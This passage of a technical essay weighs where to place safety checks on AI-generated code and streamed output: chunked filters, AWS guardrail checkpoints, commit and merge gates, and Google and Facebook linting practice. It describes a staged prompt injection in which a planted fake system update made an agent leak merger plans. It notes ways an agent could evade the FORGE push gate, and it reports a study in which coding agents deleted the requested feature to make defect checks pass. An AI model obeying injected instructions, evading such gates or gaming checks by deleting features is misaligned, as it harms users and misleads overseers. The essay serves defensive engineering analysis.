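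The same tests show how badly some filters designed for finished responses handle prefixes. The table compares four of them on StreamSafe. The middle column gives an upper limit on false alarms, calculated from the F1 score. The test set has 517 unsafe and 683 safe responses, so a filter that scores 95.3 can have raised at most about 51 false alarms, or 7% of the safe responses.

| Filter | F1 on whole responses | Implied limit on false positives, whole responses | False positives on prefixes |
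|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 95.3 | 7% | 45.4% |
| WildGuard-7B | 95.4 | 7% | 45.2% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 91.8 | 14% | 59.4% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 91.0 | 15% | 27.1% |

The rise comes partly from the larger number of checks. StreamSafe is probably also an unusually hard test for these filters, because its responses include the model's reasoning, and a model may discuss a dangerous request at length before refusing it. On the other four benchmarks, the same filters wrongly flagged between 4% and 26% of safe responses.

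SentGuard's average implies a rate of about 5% on StreamSafe, but it has an advantage there because Yu and colleagues built the benchmark and trained SentGuard on its training portion.

Yu and colleagues also trained a version of SentGuard without prefixes. On WildGuardTest, it caught 61.3% of unsafe responses within two sentences, compared with 88.7% for the version trained with prefixes. On StreamSafe, it caught 66.9%, compared with 89.8%. They conclude that training on prefixes does more than speed up flagging, because the improvement persists at later sentences. They may be right, but their comparison leaves out the false-positive rate of the version trained without prefixes, which is needed to tell whether they are.

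The size of the underlying model mattered much less. Versions of SentGuard with between 3 and 30 billion parameters performed almost identically on StreamSafe.

### When a chunk edge cuts a key in half

SentGuard's splitter would cut `find_employee` in odd places. The first chunk would end inside the host name, after `db.`, and another would end at the question mark in the database query. The password would stay in one piece, but only by luck, since a password like `tiger.42` would be split across two chunks. Such a split doesn't matter much for SentGuard, because it reads everything so far at each check and would have the whole password one chunk later.

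Many filters read less than that. Guardrails AI, which makes another library of output checks, waits by default for about a sentence of text. According to its documentation, checking only the new sentences saves money when the check is expensive. But a filter that reads only the newest chunk can miss anything split between two chunks. In AWS's example of the interval setting for Bedrock agents, an interval of 3 characters breaks the greeting "Hello, I am an Agent" into six pieces, and the last word arrives as "Age" and "nt".

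The risk is easy to calculate for a secret of known length. Suppose an access key has 40 characters and can start at any position in a 1,000-character chunk with equal probability. It fits if it starts at one of the first 961 positions. From the remaining 39, it runs over the edge, so the edge cuts 39 keys in 1,000, or 3.9%. With 50-character chunks, the key still runs over from 39 positions, but now there are only 50 positions in total, so the edge cuts 78% of keys. In general, for a key of $\ell$ characters and chunks of $C$ characters, where $C$ is at least $\ell$, the share is

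$$\frac{\ell - 1}{C}.$$

At each check, the filter reads the new chunk together with the last $\ell - 1 = 39$ characters of the earlier text as an overlap. When the key's final character arrives in a new chunk, at most 39 of the key's characters came earlier, so the filter reads the whole key at once. An overlap of 38 characters would be too short when only the final character falls in the new chunk.

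The cost is that the filter reads 39 characters twice at every edge. For a file of 10,000 characters, the totals are:

| Chunk size | Keys cut without overlap | Characters read without overlap | Characters read with a 39-character overlap | Characters read if every check starts from the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 10,000 | 10,351 | 55,000 |
| 50 | 78% | 10,000 | 17,761 | 1,005,000 |

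The overlap adds almost nothing to the amount of text to read when chunks are large, but adds 78% when they are small. It doesn't change the number of calls, which is 10 in the first row and 200 in the second.

NVIDIA's default of 50 repeated tokens covers a 40-character key, since a token of ordinary text has at least one character, and it adds 25% to the text the checker reads. NVIDIA also suggests a low-latency configuration with chunks of 50 tokens and an overlap of 20. That overlap might be too small, because tokenizers tend to break random strings into very short tokens. AWS mentions no overlap in its description of the 50-character interval, so a customer who relies on that setting to catch keys should test it with a key that crosses the boundary between two intervals.

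Overlap ensures that the filter can recognise the key, but part of the key may already have reached the user. If a chunk ends after the 39th of the key's 40 characters, that chunk passes its check and is sent, and the filter finds the key only when it checks the next chunk. A system that holds back one chunk at a time then withholds only the key's last character, which anyone can find by trying the possibilities. To prevent this, the operator must keep the last 39 characters of every chunk in the buffer until the next chunk has passed. The user then reads about one line behind, and masking works even for keys that are split between chunks.

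### Patterns with no fixed length

An overlap of $\ell - 1$ characters requires the pattern to have a maximum length. Some patterns don't have one, such as a rule that looks for an opening marker and a closing marker on the same line with anything in between. Frost (2026) points out in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* that any overlap fails on a long enough line, because the opening marker drops out of the window before the closing one arrives.

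The alternative to rereading the text is to remember how far the match has got. Frost compiles each pattern into an automaton, a small machine whose current state records which partial matches are still open. The state carries over between chunks, so chunk boundaries don't affect the match. A left-to-right language model does something similar when it keeps its hidden states for earlier tokens.

A match at the end of a chunk may be temporary. A rule for the word "color" matches when a chunk ends there, but the match disappears if the next chunk begins with an "s". Frost's matcher keeps such matches provisional until the next character arrives. It blocks only when both patterns in a pair, such as "color" and "shape", have matched. But it decides based on the text so far, so if "shape" completes the pair at the end of a chunk, the matcher blocks that chunk even if the model was about to write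 "shapes".

Frost proves that, for a restricted set of patterns, this method makes the same decision at every chunk edge as a search through the entire text so far. In about 100,000 test cases with the company's own rules, the two methods always made the same decisions. Remembering the state saves time mainly when chunks are small. For 16,384 characters of harmless text in 8-character chunks, Frost's matcher took 38 milliseconds in total, while repeated full searches took 770. With 512-character chunks, the full searches were faster, at 12 milliseconds against 29, because there were few of them and Python's built-in search is very quick.

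These are one person's measurements on one machine, and Frost founded the company whose product uses the matcher. They cover only whether the matcher applies its rules consistently, and a password that fits no rule would get through either way. Even a perfect match stops only the chunk that completes the pattern, so the user may already have received the start of a long secret.

### Flaws that overlap cannot cure

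Overlap lets a filter catch short flaws that a chunk boundary would split, but it works poorly for flaws that span much of a file. If untrusted text enters on line 5 and reaches a database command on line 40, the two ends are about 1,400 characters apart at 40 characters a line. A filter with 50-character chunks would need a 1,400-character overlap at every check, so it would read 29 times as much text, and it could still miss a flaw that spans 3,000 characters.

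A filter that reads the entire prefix doesn't have this limit, but it still can't read other files or code the model hasn't written yet, and the permission check for `find_employee` may be in either.

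## Checking the finished artifact at save, commit and merge

A check that runs only on complete files doesn't have to handle chunk edges. AWS recommends waiting until generated code is complete before checking it, in the article that HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted. The original on AWS's blog is undated, but the previous post in the series, AWS's *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro* (2026), appeared on 2 March, so AWS must have published the article between then and July.

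### The pattern AWS recommends

AWS compares its pattern to a pre-commit hook. The customer detaches the guardrail from the model call, where it would scan the output continuously, and instead sends selected text to a separate service, the ApplyGuardrail API. AWS recommends doing this at four points:

- when a user's request arrives, before the model reads it
- when the model's response is complete
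- when generated code is about to go into a file or a commit
- when an agent calls a tool that writes files or runs code

An *agent* is a model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a file reader or a command line and using the results to decide what to do next. AWS advises customers not to check the reasoning that an agent produces between these points. The same guardrail can be used at every point because, according to AWS's *Code domain support*, it handles plain language about code, pure code and mixtures of the two.

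AWS sells this filter, and the problem it describes occurs on its own service, Bedrock. In the article's scenario, a pilot with two developers goes well, but when all 15 developers on the team start work, Bedrock rejects some of their requests for arriving too fast, and code completions stop halfway. Checking less often relieves that problem, but AWS gives no detection figures for either schedule, so readers can't tell whether less frequent checking catches as many flaws.

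The push, the pull request and the merge all come after the pre-commit hook, so AWS is wrong to call the hook the last gate before changes join the shared code base.

### Has a draft crossed a trust boundary?

AWS says text between the checkpoints can go unchecked because it is ephemeral and hasn't crossed a trust boundary. That is true of text in a buffer that nobody reads and no program uses, but less true when a coding assistant streams its output, because the developer can copy `find_employee` into another file or a message before the model finishes it. AWS's sample code avoids this by waiting for the whole response before returning anything, but the developer then loses streaming. Either way, a password on the developer's own screen is a small exposure.

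Agents are a bigger problem for the premise because they also read untrusted content, such as web pages and files, in the middle of a task. AWS says to validate content that enters the system from an untrusted source, but its sample code for agents checks only the user's request and passes what the agent reads later to the model unchecked. An attacker can hide instructions in that content, which is known as *prompt injection*.

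In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) staged an attack of this kind. They asked an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini to summarise a document about an outside company and email the summary. The document contained a fake system update stating that a compliance audit required the agent to send secret merger plans to an outside address. Although its prompt prohibited leaking data, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. When the team added its own monitor, FORGE, which checks each action against fixed rules before the action runs, the agent leaked no plans and still completed its ordinary tasks.

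AWS's filter wasn't part of this experiment. It might have recognised the fake update, but the sample code would never have passed the update to it. The sample wouldn't have checked the email either, because it checks calls to only six tools: `write_file`, `create_file`, `edit_file`, `execute_code`, `run_command` and `bash`. It treats every other tool as safe, including any that the team adds later. Checking every tool except those on a list of exceptions would be more cautious.

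Even that list needs care, because an agent can leak a password just by fetching a web page. It can put the password into the address it requests, and the owner of the site can then read it. One of Palumbo and colleagues' policies therefore blocks certain web requests if the address might carry data from the agent's earlier work. A separate problem for late checks is that an agent may run its code long before anyone commits it.

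### AWS's sample code

For the write or commit checkpoint, AWS provides a Python class called `CodeCommitGuardrail`. It works like this:

1. It computes a *hash* of each changed file, a short fingerprint that changes if any character in the file changes.
2. If the hash matches the one from the file's last successful check, it skips the file.
3. Otherwise, it cuts the file into pieces of 1,000 characters and sends each piece to the guardrail separately.
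4. If the guardrail objects to any piece, the class reports a violation, and the program doesn't write the file.

Step 3 splits the finished file into pieces, which reintroduces the chunk edges that checking a finished file was supposed to avoid, although AWS calls this check comprehensive. With pieces of this size, an edge cuts through about 4% of 40-character keys. The whole file is available, so the class could easily overlap the pieces or send longer ones. Splitting the file doesn't save money, because AWS charges by the thousand characters. Another sample in the same article sends a complete response in a single call.

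Steps 1 and 2 avoid repeated work, but the cache records only each file's path and hash, not the policy that approved it. If the team bans a new topic while the program is running and the program keeps using the same checker object, it will still skip files it approved under the old policy, even if they violate the new one. Restarting the program clears the cache because the sample keeps it in memory, but a cache saved to disk would remain after a restart. Adding the policy version to each cache entry would fix this.

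A per-file cache is also unsuitable for more thorough checks. If `find_employee` relies on the web server's configuration for its permission check and somebody removes that check, the function becomes unsafe although its own hash hasn't changed.

When the guardrail detects a violation, the class reports the 1,000-character piece's starting position and first 200 characters. The flaw could be anywhere in the piece, which is about 25 lines of code, so the developer or agent may have to search for it. If those 200 characters include the password, a team that logs violations also copies the password into the log.

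Another sample decides how thoroughly to check code by searching the code and its file path for certain words. Code that contains "password" or "permission" gets the full guardrail, and code that contains "style" or "test" isn't checked until the commit. Everything else gets a light check for sensitive information only. If the developer moves the database connection to another file, `find_employee` no longer mentions a password and gets only the light check. If the developer then adds the missing call to `require_permission()`, the function gets the full guardrail, so the safer version receives more scrutiny. The search also matches parts of words, so a comment containing "latest" can count as a sign of test code.

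The commit check does less than its description suggests. A team that copies it will have a cheaper content filter, not a thorough review of the finished code. These are examples for a blog post, though, and a customer can improve them.

### How a gate works

Suppose a team puts a gate at the merge, and a developer opens a pull request that adds `find_employee`. Opening the pull request triggers the gate, and every later change must trigger it again. Otherwise, somebody could get a harmless version approved and then push a different one.

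The gate has to check the right version of the code. A commit records the version that the developer *staged*, or marked for inclusion, but the file in the folder may have changed since then. A hook that reads the file in the folder can therefore approve code that isn't in the commit.

Two changes can each be safe alone but unsafe once merged. One pull request might remove the permission check from the web server's configuration because all the existing functions check permissions themselves. Another might add `find_employee`, which relies on the check in the configuration. Both can pass when tested against the old main branch, and only a check on the merged result can find the problem.

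The gate then runs its tools, ideally starting with fast ones, such as a secret scanner and a linter, before the slower tests and static analysis. A tool may crash or time out, so the team has to decide in advance what happens if there is no result. A gate that *fails closed* blocks the change until the tool has run, while one that *fails open* lets the change through, as GitHub's push protection does when its scan times out.

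Some findings, which might include a detected password, should block the merge, while others, such as an unused variable, may only need a comment. AWS recommends starting its own filter in detect mode, which reports problems without blocking anything, and adjusting the filter's strength based on its false alarms. In detect mode, the team can see how often the gate would have stopped harmless work.

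Some blocks will still be mistaken, so somebody needs the authority to override them. The agent that wrote the code shouldn't have that authority, and preferably neither should the developer who submitted it. Each override should apply to one finding in one version of the code, and the team should record who made it and why. Developers can skip local hooks, so the mandatory check should run on the server.

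Finally, the approval must apply to the exact content that moves on. Let $x$ be that content, $H(x)$ its hash, $p$ the current policy and $R$ the gate's record of past checks. The gate should follow the rule

$$\text{allow}(x) \iff \big(H(x),\, p,\, \text{pass}\big) \in R.$$

If anyone changes a character after the check, the new hash has no entry in $R$, and the gate has to check again. It also has to check again if the team changes the policy. Git makes file changes easy to detect because it already identifies each commit by a hash that depends on the files and their history. If a check looks at how files work together, $x$ has to be the whole repository.

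### A push gate for a coding agent

Palumbo and colleagues built a gate that ties approval to the order of events instead of a hash. They connected FORGE to the coding agent in Copilot Chat, an assistant in Microsoft's code editor VS Code. The agent can edit files, run commands, including `git push`, and use three scanners, which look for secrets, dependencies with known vulnerabilities and flaws in the code itself.

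FORGE records the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, along with which of them may have influenced which later ones. When the agent tries to push, FORGE checks this record to confirm that each edit was followed by a passing scan for secrets and another for code flaws. If the edit changed the project's list of dependencies, it also needs a passing dependency scan.

For each type of scan, let $E$ be the edits that need it, $S$ the scans that passed and $q$ the attempted push. The symbol $\prec$ means that one event came before another and may have influenced it. FORGE applies the rule

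$$\text{block}(q) \iff \text{there is an } e \in E \text{ with no } s \in S \text{ such that } e \prec s \prec q.$$

A push therefore succeeds if the agent edits, then scans, and the scan passes. It fails if the agent scans only before editing. If the agent edits again after the scan, FORGE blocks the push because the second edit hasn't been scanned.

In the team's example, a user asks the agent to add a search function to a small web service. The agent writes code that inserts the user's search text directly into a database command, the classic flaw that the question mark in `find_employee` prevents. The unit tests pass because none of them tries an attack. When the agent tries to push, FORGE blocks the command with an instruction to run the code scanner. The scanner finds the flaw, and the agent rewrites the query. Both required scans then pass, and the second push succeeds.

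A second rule prevents the agent from leaving all the scanning until the end. Once more than 1,000 changed lines have accumulated without a passing code scan, FORGE blocks further edits until a scan passes. This doesn't change what can get through the push gate, but it helps find flaws sooner, before much other code depends on them. Palumbo and colleagues chose the limit for their demonstration and say that larger projects would need a different one.

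The case study shows that the gate can work, but it doesn't measure how often it does. The team acknowledges that anything the scanners miss also gets past the gate. It also says that prompt injection can't bypass the gate's rules, which is true only if FORGE recognises every push and edit. FORGE recognises a push by the text `git push` in the command, so it could miss one if the agent ran a script, such as `deploy.sh`, that pushed the code. It could also miss an edit made through the command line, unless the rules cover it. Because FORGE records what the agent does, it could also miss a change that the developer types into the editor after the last scan.

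Another weakness of the published rule for the code scan is that it accepts any result that contains the letters "PASS". A failed scan that quotes the line `DB_PASSWORD = "tiger-42"` could therefore count as a pass. A scanner that returned a separate pass-or-fail value would avoid this.

### GitHub's gates on the server

GitHub's push protection runs on the server that receives the code, so it can scan pushes from people, agents and scripts in the same way, without having to recognise a command. But it blocks only credentials that it can recognise with few false alarms. The password `tiger-42` looks like any other short string, unlike a cloud access key, so push protection would probably let `find_employee` through with the password in it.

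A server gate also has to check every commit in a push, not just the latest version of the files. Suppose the agent commits `find_employee` with a real access key in it, and a gate blocks the push. The agent then moves the key to a protected store and makes a second commit. The current files are clean, but the push contains both commits, and anyone who receives it can find the key in the first one. FORGE's rule would allow this push if the secret scanner read only the current files, because the edit that added the key now has a later passing scan. The agent needs to rewrite the first commit to remove the key before pushing.

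For flaws other than secrets, the main gate on GitHub is the merge into a protected branch, where the team can apply the same requirements to an agent's code as to a colleague's, including human review. The code is already on the server by then, so this gate is too late to keep the key off it, but it can still catch the problem with the permission check before the code is merged.

### After a failed check

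A gate that only blocks work leaves the developer or agent with an unfinished task, and what they do next depends on the message that comes with the refusal. Palumbo and colleagues tested this outside coding, with agents that look up drug labels in a US Food and Drug Administration database. FORGE blocked 40 lookups because the agents hadn't obtained approval first, and its message named the tool to call to get it. All 15 trials still ended with the correct answer, though the average trial took 67 seconds instead of 59.

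Agents recovered much less often in another of the team's tests, based on the AgentDojo benchmark for prompt injection. In the 151 runs without an attack where FORGE refused at least one action, the agent completed the task 36 times. This is probably because a missing approval has an obvious remedy, while an agent that needs a forbidden action may have no other way to finish. The push gate is more like the drug-label case, because the agent can nearly always run the scanner and fix what it finds.

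A simpler option is to discard the code and have the model write it again. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this option, with static analysis at commit time, as an alternative to its own method, which improves the model's instructions in advance. Its main results show why some such check is necessary. The researchers gave language models 250 harmless programming tasks, told them to write secure code and named the weaknesses to avoid. The static analyser Semgrep still found a weakness in 23% of the outputs on average. In 12.7% of cases, the code had a weakness but passed its unit tests, so a gate with only those tests would have accepted it.

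Einstein and colleagues built the tasks around 25 common weaknesses and selected ones that had already led to flawed code, so the 23% is not the rate for ordinary programming.

How much regeneration helps depends on how the failures are distributed. Suppose task $i$ fails the scan with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, independently of earlier attempts, and the average over all $n$ tasks is $\bar p$. The share of tasks that still fail after $k$ attempts lies between two limits:

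$$\bar p^{\,k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,k} \;\le\; \bar p.$$

With $\bar p = 0.23$ and three attempts, between about 1.2% and 23% of tasks still fail. The lower limit applies if all tasks are equally difficult, and the upper limit applies if some tasks always fail and the others never do. If a quarter of the tasks fail 80% of the time and the rest fail 4% of the time, the average is still 23%, but about 13% of tasks fail all three attempts. A retry limit therefore needs a fallback, such as handing the code to a person. Telling the model what the scanner found should help more than just asking again, because it can change $p_i$.

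Code can also pass the scan and still be insecure. Semgrep examined each result as a single file, so it couldn't have detected whether there was a permission check elsewhere in a repository. A system that keeps generating code until the scanner reports no problems may end up with a flaw that the scanner can't detect.

Einstein and colleagues' method reduces failures before any gate runs. They use the scanner's findings to rewrite the general instructions that the model receives with every task. This lowered the rate of detected weaknesses by up to 48%, and the code passed its tests as often or nearly as often as before. The search for better instructions cost about $150 per model.

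### Repair or deletion

The quickest way to clear both flaws in `find_employee` is to delete the function. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, found that coding agents often do something like this. She prepared 30 pull requests for ten open-source projects, each adding a small feature, and planted 31 defects in 25 of them. Most defects broke a project rule, such as a ban on importing code from one layer of the program into another.

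Three Claude models of different sizes then worked on every pull request five times under each of several conditions. In one, the agent had to review the change and fix any problems by itself. In another, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. These findings gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair, but not the corrected code. The checker also flagged cases where the agent had removed a file that the pull request was supposed to add. In a third, Wynter turned off this deletion check.

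In the table, a repair counts only if the defects are gone, the code compiles and the feature is still there. The last three columns count the runs, out of 125, in which the agent cleared the defects but removed or emptied a new file, or undid a renaming that was the purpose of the change.

| Model | Repaired, agent alone | Repaired, with findings | Feature removed, agent alone | Feature removed, with findings | Feature removed, with findings but no deletion check |
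|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | 26% | 69% | 13 | 7 | 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 46% | 90% | 31 | 2 | 29 |
| Fable 5.1 (large) | 45% | 93% | 44 | 0 | 17 |

The largest model removed the feature most often when it worked alone. A gate that tested only for the planted defects would have passed 80% of its runs, although only 45% were proper repairs. Reporting findings without the deletion check led the small model to remove the feature more often and barely changed how often the medium one did. The deletion check was therefore a large part of what kept the features in place, and a gate that reports violations to an agent should also check that the requested feature still exists.

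Deletion is sometimes the right response. In another of Palumbo and colleagues' case studies, an assistant's answer about when someone was free revealed private details, such as medical appointments. After FORGE blocked the answer, the assistant had to revise it using only the rejected text and a description of the violation. It could remove details but couldn't look up new ones, which is appropriate for a privacy filter. In code, the same approach would encourage the agent to remove the feature.

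Other repairs failed to compile. When the small model was given findings, it produced 107 repairs that passed Wynter's static check, but only 86 of them also compiled and kept the feature. The agents had no tools for compiling code or running tests, so they couldn't have noticed these mistakes. A gate should rerun all its checks after a repair, including those the code passed the first time.

Wynter's company makes CodeAssure, and the comparison favours it in some ways. The checker detected all 31 planted defects, so the agents that used it always had correct findings to work from, and they could make a second attempt if problems remained. A checker that missed defects or raised false alarms would help less. The largest gains came where the rule wasn't visible in the code. When the defect was visible, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name, the agents repaired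 it in 14 or 15 of 15 runs without help.

With the findings, the medium model repaired 90% of its runs at an average cost of $0.17 per change, while the large model without them repaired 45% at $0.91. These costs include the checker's usage charges but not its licence fee.

On the five pull requests without defects, the agents working alone usually changed the code anyway. With CodeAssure, which reported nothing to fix, they made no code edits. Apparently, telling an agent to find and fix problems can cause unnecessary changes, each of which would have to go through the gate again.

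Wynter also ran nine free tools, including Semgrep, SonarQube and the usual linters and compilers for each language, on the same pull requests with standard settings. Together they detected 8 of the 31 defects, so a gate made of these tools with those settings would have let most of the defects into the main branch. Many of the rules were specific to one project, so standard settings could hardly have covered them, and a team that added its own rules to its linter would probably catch more.

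## What linting and continuous integration show

AWS supports its advice by saying that programmers don't run a linter after every line. Few start one by hand that often, but many use an editor that does it for them. While the developer types, the editor sends the code to a *language server*, a background program that analyses it and returns *diagnostics*, the errors and warnings that the editor underlines. The editor can underline a misspelt function name before the developer finishes the line.

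These underlines don't block anything. A developer halfway through a function expects some of them and keeps typing, so many software teams already check code continuously without a gate. Stricter checks come later, and Google and Facebook have both published accounts of how they decided where to put them.

### Google's checks, from the editor to the merge

The table shows where Google ran its checks in 2018, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018). Google's engineers use "commit" for the step that puts code into the shared codebase. The table calls this step a merge because it comes after code review.

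| Point | What runs | Why there |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | Analyses in some popular editors | The warning comes early, but engineers use too many different editors for Google to rely on it |
| Build | Compiler errors for mistakes that make code incorrect | Engineers ignored compiler warnings, but they can't ignore a failed build |
| Code review | Comments on the proposed change, including its style | Engineers are preparing the code for others to read and can judge an uncertain finding |
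| Merge | Blocking checks that individual teams ask for | Some teams have narrow checks that raise no false alarms |
| After the merge | Tests on every change | They show whose change broke the build or a test |
| Whole codebase, on demand | Searches by specialists, for instance for privacy problems | Some findings need the entire codebase and an expert to judge them |

Google's tolerance for false alarms depends mainly on whether the check blocks work. A check that can break the build must have no *effective false positives*, which are reports that the developer doesn't act on, even if the fault is real. For a check that only comments during review, up to 10% of reports may be effective false positives. Reviewers and authors can click "Not useful" on a comment, and if this happens too often for one analyser, Google disables it until somebody improves it.

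Google's 10% is a share of the reports, so it's much stricter than a false-positive rate of 10%, which would be a share of the harmless items. Let $\pi$ be the share of items with a flaw, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate. If developers act on every correct report, the share of useless reports stays at or below $q$ only if

$$f \le \frac{q}{1-q} \cdot \frac{r\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Nearly 30% of the alerts from the password filter in the first section were false, so Google wouldn't have accepted it even for comments. To meet the 10% limit on false alerts, the filter's false-positive rate would have to be about 0.5% instead of 2%. If one function in 200 contained a password, rather than one in 20, the rate would have to be about 0.05%.

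Google also delays some checks until review because they would get in the way earlier. An engineer who is debugging may disable a block of code for a minute, and it would be annoying if the build failed because that block can no longer run. This is good support for AWS's view that a draft doesn't need the same checks as finished work. But Google generally advises reporting problems as early as possible, and moving a check into the compiler whenever it's accurate enough.

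Google's system can also test a change before the merge, to avoid breaking other projects that depend on the code. After the merge, it tests every change and notifies the engineer if something broke. These later tests don't block the merge, but they run on the merged code, so they can catch changes that fail only in combination.

A late test result does more harm when the company can't easily replace the faulty version. Google can release a corrected version of an online service fairly easily. Facebook updates its website several times a day but releases new versions of its mobile apps only weekly, and some people don't install them. A bug that is fixed on the server within an hour might therefore remain on someone's phone for a year.

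### Overnight lists and review comments

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) reports that the company first ran Infer, a static analyser that looks for likely crashes and similar faults, once a night on the entire codebase of its Android app. The Infer team reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false.

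The team then ran Infer on each code change submitted for review and posted its findings as comments in the review tool. The share of reported issues that developers fixed rose to over 70%, though the analysis and its false-positive rate were unchanged. An undated Facebook post gives a figure of around 80%.

Facebook's developers described two problems with overnight reports. An overnight report interrupts a developer's current work, while a comment at review concerns code the developer already has in mind. The report may also reach the wrong person, because whoever wrote the faulty line may have moved to another project or left the company.

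Google had a similar experience with FindBugs, which looks for common mistakes in Java code. From 2006, FindBugs ran every night and listed its findings on a dashboard that few engineers visited. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Google then tried posting the findings as review comments, which also failed. Engineers lost confidence in the tool because of useless reports, and colleagues with different settings saw different findings for the same code. Google dropped the comments in 2011, when it replaced its review tool. Its later system, Tricorder, succeeded in showing findings during code review, with stricter rules about what it could report.

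The rise from near zero to 70% at Facebook probably overstates the effect of timing. It is a before-and-after comparison, and the first figure is based on at most 30 issues. The nightly run also covered old code, whereas the review comments reported only issues introduced by the new change. Old bugs have already survived testing and use, so many of them may not matter much.

Google found evidence of this in a survey. Engineers considered 74% of the issues they had seen as compiler errors to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in code already in the codebase. The worst of the old bugs had presumably been found already in other ways that took more effort. So Facebook's two deployments differed in which bugs they reported as well as when.

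Both companies also compare review with a later stage, so their results are good evidence against leaving findings until after the merge. They don't show that a team can skip the checks before review.

Batch results can still be useful to people whose job is to read them. Facebook's security engineers use a second analyser, Zoncolan, to search all of the website's code for every instance of a problem, and they accept more false alarms than other developers. Zoncolan also runs on each change, and detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs.

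A better argument for checkpoints is that a check limited to one function would miss bugs that run through several, which Infer can find. In 2017, Facebook looked at fixes in several categories, including security issues, and found that in some categories more than half involved such bugs. Infer found one bug in the encryption library OpenSSL where the path to the fault had 61 steps.

Facebook aims to finish this kind of analysis in 15 to 20 minutes per change on average, including the time to fetch and build the code. Running Infer on a whole app can take more than an hour. Google's system is faster but runs simpler checks, and *Tricorder: Building a Program Analysis Ecosystem* (2015) requires results within a couple of minutes. Both systems are fast enough for a review that takes hours but far too slow to run after every line.

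### Does a late fix cost more?

People who argue for early checks often say that a defect found late costs many times more to fix than one found early. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced this claim in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* and found that nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*, or to his related work. The book's data, from large systems of the 1970s, showed costs rising up to a hundredfold before delivery.

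Much of the later evidence that software defects cost more to fix the later they are found is weaker than it looks. Menzies and colleagues examined a table from another paper that listed nine entries as studies of the effect. Only Boehm's book was based on real data from multiple projects, and four of the other entries were fictitious examples. Some independent evidence supports the claim. For example, a 1995 report from the telecoms company Nortel found that fixing software in the field cost far more than fixing it during system tests. Other projects found little or no increase, and the raw data for most of the older studies are no longer available.

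Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged when they introduced each defect, when they removed it and how many minutes they worked. The researchers said that a delayed defect was "very much more" difficult to fix if the cost $m_j$ in phase $j$ exceeded the costs in all earlier phases combined:

$$m_j > \sum_{i=1}^{j-1} m_i.$$

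The table gives the median minutes per defect. The team divided the working time in each removal phase by the number of defects removed, so the figures include the time spent finding defects and checking fixes.

| When the team removed the defect | Mistakes made in coding | Mistakes made in the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the requirements | – | 13 |
| Author's own review of the code | 10 | – |
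| Colleagues' inspection of the code | 10 | 13 |
| Unit tests | 12 | 10 |
| Integration tests | 14 | 33 |
| System tests | 13 | 24 |
| Acceptance tests with users | 16 | – |

Coding mistakes took somewhat longer to fix in the later tests, but not close to ten or a hundred times longer. Requirements mistakes took about two and a half times as long in integration tests as at the first review, but the times varied so much that the difference wasn't statistically significant. The only significant increase was for planning mistakes, which took 24 minutes to fix in unit tests, compared with 8 at the first review.

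The study stopped at delivery, so it has no data on the consequences of defects once customers have the software. It didn't consider severity, and about a quarter of the defects were in documentation. All the projects used the Team Software Process, a method with frequent reviews, which may have helped the teams avoid the worst late defects. Two of the paper's authors work for the organization that developed and promotes the method.

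The logs also exclude mistakes that a developer noticed while still writing the code. The earliest fix for a coding mistake in this data is therefore at the first review, so the study doesn't show whether an underline in the editor saves more time than a comment at review.

For `find_employee`, the results suggest that correcting the code at commit takes about as long as correcting it a few minutes earlier. Once the code is pushed, somebody also has to revoke the password and find out who may have seen it, and the table doesn't include that work. The reason to run a safety check early is therefore to avoid exposing the password, not that later fixes generally take longer.

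### Feedback for coding agents

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, built a linter into the command that their agent used to edit files, as a substitute for the underlined errors a person would see in an editor. The linter checked the file after each edit. If the edit introduced certain errors, such as broken syntax, the system discarded it, showed the agent the error with the code before and after, and prompted it to try again.

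The team tested this with GPT-4 Turbo on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in Python projects. The agent solved 18.0% of them with this edit command and 10.3% without it. But the command also let the agent replace a range of lines in one step and showed it the updated file, so the difference of 7.7 percentage points isn't due to the linter alone. The result is also old, and newer models presumably make fewer syntax errors for such a linter to catch.

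A check that rejects individual edits also has to allow work in progress. If an agent renames `find_employee` in one edit and updates the code that calls it in the next, the program refers to a missing function after the first edit. A check for unknown names would reject that edit, although the two edits together are correct. Syntax is safer to enforce, because an agent can usually keep each file syntactically valid after every edit.

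Later systems give the agent more information after each change, often without rejecting anything. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) notes that coding agents already use tests, builds and type checkers to validate their work at the end of a task. It proposes also using a language server's findings at each step as a training signal. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes an agent that automatically receives diagnostics after relevant code changes. The system ranks them, removes duplicates and limits how many can come from one file, so that one badly broken file doesn't crowd out diagnostics from the others. The paper also warns that these diagnostics don't establish whether the program's business logic is correct, and the missing permission check in `find_employee` is a business logic error.

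Feedback from static analysis and tests helps agents repair code. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent at Meta that tries to repair code after a test fails. The agent reads the code, writes a patch and receives the results of static analysis and tests, which it can use to revise the patch. On 123 real test failures, it solved 28.5% without this feedback and 42.3% with it, using 11.8 rounds of feedback on average.

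That experiment compares feedback with no feedback, so it doesn't show when the feedback should arrive. To test that, researchers would have to give the same agent the same tools and tasks, and change only whether it gets the findings after each edit or all at once when it would otherwise stop. Early feedback might prevent the agent from building on a mistake, but it might also distract the agent with errors that its next edit would have removed.

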